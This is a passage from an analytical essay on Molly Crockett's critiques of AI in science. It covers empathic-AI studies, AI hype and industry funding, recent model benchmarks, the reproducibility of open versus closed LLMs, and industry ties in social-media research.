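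On the Mind & Life Podcast, before those results came out, Crockett asked whether claims about empathic AI rely on a definition that "stacks the deck" for the machine. The raters in these studies judge writing meant for somebody else and do not need comforting themselves. In *Empathy, Thick and Thin*, Crockett uses "thick empathy" to mean something fuller than such ratings can measure. An example might be a friend who comes over after a funeral, says very little, cooks dinner and calls again on the anniversary. A rater who saw only the friend's words might give them a low score.

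The ratings are also open to doubt because an LLM can combine what a great many people have written to comfort others, while each human in the experiment works alone. *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026) compares this to the wisdom of the crowd, the finding that an average of many people's guesses often beats a single person's. Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth, said in Dartmouth's *Quoted* (2026), "We are getting a synthesis of human empathy."

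The raters may not be very good judges, either. According to Northwestern's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026), LLMs judged empathy in written conversations almost as well as experts did, and much better than ordinary people. This weakens studies that rely on ordinary raters. It also suggests that LLMs have learned a good deal about how people express empathy, whether or not the models feel any.

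Inzlicht does not claim that AI feels empathy. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues set that question aside in *In praise of empathic AI* (2024) and asked whether AI's expressions of empathy could help people feel heard and cared for. People get tired, avoid strangers' troubles and favour their own group, but ChatGPT showed none of these faults in the team's informal tests. Inzlicht later explained in *The Anti-Anti Approach* (2024) that the paper was mainly a defence of AI against critics such as the neuroscientist Anat Perry, whose criticism he felt was mistaken.

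Inzlicht has also objected to criticism of the method. Psychologists were using written, artificial tasks long before they studied AI, and he thinks it unfair to reject such tasks only when AI does well on them. He is right that researchers did not choose these tasks to favour AI. But a standard method can still be a poor measure of what people want from a friend, and Crockett can criticise the older studies for the same reason, since she objects to DEAD tasks in general.

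The two sides are closer on who should rate empathy. Inzlicht and colleagues wrote that researchers should ask the people who receive it, because a skilful reply might still leave them unmoved. Inzlicht's 2025 study nevertheless used outside raters again.

Nautilus described experiments that did ask recipients. In one, AI had written all the replies, but people felt better when they thought a human had written them. In another, 40 percent were willing to wait up to two years for a human's response instead of getting a chatbot's immediately, which suggests that many people want more than the right words. The other 60 percent preferred the chatbot, which could also support Inzlicht's view.

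Part of the dispute is about what "empathy" means. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, the psychologist Mark Davis remarks that everybody has a definition of empathy and nobody agrees. *Rethinking empathy in the age of AI* proposes defining it by the functions it serves in different relationships. On that approach, both Inzlicht's view of a kind message at three in the morning and Crockett's view of friendship could be right.

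Crockett once described human empathy less generously. In *Could Thinking Machines Bridge The Empathy Gap?* (2015), Crockett called the distress we feel at other people's pain "mere simulations", because nobody can experience another person's life directly. Nine years later, Crockett recalled their mind and the Dalai Lama's "coming together".

Crockett is also concerned about how chatbots will affect human relationships. Friends and therapists are not available 24 hours a day, and Crockett cited the MIT scholar Sherry Turkle's warning that people who get used to constant support from chatbots may come to expect it from one another. Inzlicht and colleagues listed a similar risk in 2024, and also suggested that people might leave empathy to AI and get worse at it.

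Some evidence now supports a version of this. *Go Cry to GPT* reports, from four studies, that people who saw AI as more capable of empathy were less willing to empathise with others. They were also less willing to empathise with someone who had already received support from an LLM. The studies measured willingness, so they don't show whether friendships weaken over several years.

Few studies have followed people for even a few weeks. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more ended up lonelier and spent less time with other people. But participants chose how long to use it each day, so loneliness may have led to the heavier use. Inzlicht agrees that longer studies are the next step.

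## AI hype, industry money and the advice to universities and funders

Crockett wants scientists to see how much people contribute to research, and thinks AI hype makes this harder. Crockett uses "hype" to mean narratives about what AI is and what it can do, many of which come from industry. The claim that AI will soon run the whole laboratory is hype, even though a particular tool, such as a program that counts cells in microscope images, may do what its makers promised. Funders and universities often have to act on such claims years before anyone can check them.

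### Two plans for an AI scientist

On Bender and Hanna's podcast in April 2024, Crockett and Messeri discussed the Nobel Turing Challenge, a project to develop AI systems that can make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize largely on their own by 2050. The systems would choose research questions, form hypotheses, plan and run experiments, and use the results to decide what to ask next. The organisers wonder whether such a system would behave so much like the best human scientists that the Nobel committee would not notice it was a machine, or whether its behaviour would be obviously different.

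Crockett pointed out that the organisers switch between describing AI as humanlike and as superhuman, as many scientists had done in the articles Crockett and Messeri reviewed. Crockett said the two ideas were in tension. A system could be both, writing like a person and calculating far faster than one, but combining the two ideas makes failure hard to recognise. If an AI system does something no good scientist would do, the organisers say they may consider it "an alternative form of science".

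Hiroaki Kitano set out the idea in a 2021 article in npj Systems Biology and Applications. He was the journal's editor-in-chief and, according to Hanna, the head of Sony AI. Messeri did not doubt his interest in science, but said it matters whether a forecast about AI in science comes from a scientist or an AI researcher at a company.

Kitano called speeding up discovery one of the most important endeavours. Crockett heard inevitability "oozing through all of the language", along with a demand for ever more output. The complaint about inevitability is a little unfair, because people who are sure of success don't usually set a challenge with a deadline 29 years away. But Kitano does seem to take for granted that science needs to go faster, which is the assumption Crockett most wants to question.

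In October 2023, the US National Academies held a two-day workshop in Washington on AI as "an autonomous researcher". One stated aim was to discuss which disciplines should invest more in AI scientists. Speakers included Kitano and people from Google and the software company Palantir. The programme included ethics, but Messeri objected that people who discuss the risks of AI scientists have already accepted them as the thing to plan for.

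Messeri was stunned that an idea could go from a journal article to a National Academies workshop in two years. She admitted she couldn't tell from searching online how it had happened. Kitano's article may have contributed less than she suspected, since AI researchers had been trying to automate discovery for decades.

Crockett watched a little of the two-day workshop and got the impression that people from science, government and industry were mostly asking where to put their money to get the best payoff from AI scientists. That is thin evidence, but the agenda supports it, with a session on "where to make investments in AI". Funders have to ask this question, but they also need to ask whether the same money would achieve more if spent on human scientists. None of the session titles that Bender read out mentioned that second question.

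### How money changes the questions

Suppose the psychologist who studies forgiveness needs a grant, and a funder has announced a programme on AI in social science. The psychologist could spend a year living with families or analyse a million online apologies, but only the second project fits the programme. The psychologist wins the grant and hires students who know how to analyse text. Ten years later, these students are reviewing grant applications, and few of them know how to judge a proposal to live with families.

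Crockett said on the podcast that this process starts because AI has prestige and attracts funding, so social scientists who use it may get more resources and power, and crowd out questions that AI models can't answer well. In *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, a short essay for the journal Daedalus, Crockett (2026) adds that social scientists increasingly seek money from technology companies as public funding becomes scarcer. This encourages them to choose questions those companies like. A social media company might gladly pay for research on why users believe false headlines, but not for research on whether its own algorithm spreads them.

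The podcast also covered a news story about a clinic that offered a patient an AI analysis of her mammogram for an extra $40. Crockett said the offer made the patient wonder whether an ordinary mammogram was accurate enough. They worried that adding AI to science would likewise make methods without it seem less scientific. A funder could test this by giving reviewers two versions of the same proposal, only one of which mentions AI.

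Universities are under similar pressure in their teaching. Hanna said administrators were rushing to teach students to use AI tools so they would not be left behind. Ohio State's plans to use AI in the classroom, which came up in Crockett's conversation on Many Minds, are part of the same trend. Bender had told a group of university deans that AI was becoming their problem because of the money behind it, not because of any big technical breakthrough. Her claim was debatable in 2024 and is much harder to defend now.

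### AlphaFold and the models of 2026

Crockett had good reason in 2024 to agree with Listgarten that AlphaFold was a rare case. The model learned from scientists' careful records of which amino acid sequences fold into which protein structures, and few fields have similar records.

A second DeepMind project seemed to confirm this. The company had announced 2.2 million new materials, but when the materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample, they found none that was credible, useful and novel. Cheetham still thought the general method probably worked quite well if researchers aimed it at specific needs.

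General-purpose models have since done well without a dataset like AlphaFold's. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 of the final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 each. The researchers had first marked several correct answers wrong because the human solutions contained errors.

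Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. This is weaker evidence because Anthropic sells Claude, its own models supplied the ratings, and people supervised the work. AI research is also unusually well suited to AI, since much of it is writing code and running experiments on a computer. Even so, generous ratings alone probably can't explain such a large rise in six months.

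The physics test and the year's results in mathematics make Crockett's 2024 forecast look too pessimistic, at least for problems with answers that someone can check. Bender said on the podcast that the narratives present AI's future in science as possible, inevitable and beneficial, and she rejected all three claims. The new evidence mostly concerns whether that future is possible. Physicists still chose the 50 calculations and defined them clearly, so the test doesn't show whether an AI system would have picked questions worth asking.

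Crockett's worries about who controls the models, who pays for research and which methods lose support apply even if AI works well. Better AI could even increase competition for funding. But it also gives funders a good reason to spend more on AI. If a $3 calculation can save a physicist a day, a physics department can justify paying for it without relying on hype.

AI's success in one field can raise its prestige in another where nobody has shown that it works. Bender, for example, found a review of ChatGPT in dentistry that claimed it could read dental X-rays, which a text program of that kind could not do. The reviewers had taken the claim from another review, about separate image-recognition programs, and treated them all as "AI". Messeri said that talk of "the AI scientist" causes the same confusion and makes good applications harder to find. A sociologist who reads about the physics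 results could likewise conclude that AI must also be good at explaining why marriages fail.

### Tools that researchers can check

Crockett's advice in Daedalus is meant to protect "epistemic agency", researchers' control over what they ask, how they inquire and what they conclude. Crockett first recommends building automated tools for specific scientific tasks, and contrasts these with "fantasies" of superintelligent general-purpose systems that replace scientists, a word that has quickly become less apt.

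A better argument for specific tools is that a laboratory can test them thoroughly. A team that wants to label outrage in tweets can compare a program's labels with those of human readers and learn where it goes wrong. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, also point out that the smaller language models researchers often train for such work can give exactly the same output every time, if the team fixes the software and the random settings. For labelling tweets, this consistency may matter more than the ability to do theoretical physics, and the models behind chatbots generally lack it.

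Crockett's second recommendation is to insist on open-source models with transparent documentation. OpenAI has not disclosed the training data for its GPT models, so researchers can't easily account for their biases. Companies also change their models without warning, and Crockett cites a working paper by the political scientists Christopher Barrie, Alexis Palmer and Arthur Spirling on this point.

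Barrie, Palmer and Spirling had the same model label the same texts repeatedly over several months, and compared different models and versions on the same task. According to Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, the team found that even a single model's labels varied enough to affect the statistical results researchers would draw from them. The language models varied more from run to run than human crowd workers did, except for a version of Llama, Meta's downloadable model, which the team had installed on its own computers and which varied less than the humans.

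Timoneda and Vallejo Vera agree with most of this, but consider the comparison with humans lopsided because it used several models but only one pool of workers. Several pools might have disagreed more. They also note that the Llama result suggests the problem lies with models that companies control more than with LLMs in general, which strengthens Crockett's case for open models.

However, openness doesn't help a researcher decide which model's results to trust. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* compares how three leading models, using the same rules, rated different jobs' exposure to AI. The highest average rating was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between models fell as low as 57 percent. In one analysis, switching models changed a county-level estimate from negative and statistically significant to positive and insignificant.

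If the three models had been open, other researchers could have repeated each result exactly but still not known which was right. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend correcting for such errors with a set of carefully hand-labelled texts. This makes the final estimates less precise, though combining several open models recovers much of the lost precision.

Researchers lose less by avoiding closed models than they might expect. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Few social scientists need the last three months of progress to label tweets, though a mathematician attempting a famous problem might.

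A downloadable model comes as a file of weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone who keeps a copy can use the same model years later, whatever its developer does. But many laboratories lack the computers to run the largest models, so they pay a company to run them. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different hosts, to classify sentences from British manifestos. They found that choosing an open model and setting its randomness to zero was not enough to make the results reproducible.

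Researchers also can't tell from the weights what data a model was trained on, so Crockett's concern about whose viewpoints a model has absorbed applies to many downloadable models as well as to GPT. Researchers who insist on knowing the training data have fewer models to choose from, and Raschka's figure does not measure the drawbacks of having fewer options.

An absolute ban on closed models would go too far, because a team that wants to know how ChatGPT affects its users has to study ChatGPT. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* finds closed models generally unsuited to science but allows for exceptions, and recommends that researchers justify their choice of model. Crockett has since returned to the subject with some of the same people. In *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, Crockett, with McLoughlin, Palmer and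 colleagues (2026), called for giving priority to open models and standardising how researchers report their use. Crockett and Barrie also worked with Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) on *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*. A checklist can help readers see which model the researchers used and how, though it will not make a closed model stable.

### Paying for independent research

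Crockett's third recommendation is to keep investing in qualitative and ethnographic research, which can study parts of social life that are hard to quantify. Bender similarly thought universities should respond to AI hype by increasing funding across the disciplines, especially in the humanities and social sciences. Crockett does not say how much money this research should get or what a university with a fixed budget should cut to pay for it.

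The fourth and fifth recommendations are to require more openness about industry funding and to encourage research independent of industry. Crockett cites *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025), which describes how companies can influence science without anyone committing fraud. A company can fund honest researchers whose methods or interests already suit it, without interfering in their work. Those researchers' careers then advance faster than their colleagues'. A company can also pay for good research on other causes of a problem linked to its products, as Coca-Cola did when it funded studies of obesity and lack of exercise.

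Bak-Coleman and colleagues also compare the statistical standards in studies of Facebook. When Meta's researchers looked for benefits to well-being, they accepted results with a p-value below 0.1, a looser threshold than the usual 0.05. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.) In a later collaboration between Meta and academics, people who left Facebook before the 2020 election were less likely to vote for Trump, with a p-value of 0.015. After the team corrected for having tested many outcomes, the p-value rose to 0.076, which they did not count as significant, though it would have passed the looser threshold. The correction is good practice, but readers may accept both conclusions without allowing for the different standards.

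A later study, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues' *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), is the best source for figures on how common industry ties are. The team collected 295 articles on social media, with 1,210 authors, from Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals. They used public records to check whether any author had worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the journal's disclosure period, which ranged from three to five years.

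Forty-nine percent of the articles had such a tie, but readers could have found it in only 20 percent of them, even by checking the authors' employers and the acknowledgements. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 percent had ties. Only 21 percent of authors had one, because industry support was concentrated among a few researchers who publish a lot. Authors with six or more of these articles almost always had a tie.

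An industry tie doesn't necessarily mean bias. The team counted a scientist who had written a paper with a Google employee and then studied Twitter, and who might understandably not have thought to declare the tie. The choice of topics is more suggestive, because articles with industry ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. Crockett would expect this pattern, although Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't prove that funding caused it. Companies may simply find it easier to share data about users than to reveal their algorithms.

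The study covers social media, not AI, so its percentages may not apply to research on LLMs. Disclosure would be an easy remedy in either field. Journals already have rules about it, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues mainly want them to ask for it more clearly and enforce those rules. They do not want to ban collaboration with companies, which can give academics data they could not get otherwise.

Independent research costs far more. Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024. If 1 percent of that went to studying how its products affect people, it would exceed the $267 million that the US government spent on misinformation research during the four years of the Biden administration. Independent researchers also need data. Crockett's outrage studies relied on millions of tweets, but X, formerly Twitter, has since ended affordable access for academics. It told some researchers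 to delete the data they already had or pay $42,000 a month. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see more promise in laws such as the European Union's Digital Services Act, which provides a basis for requiring platforms to share data with researchers.
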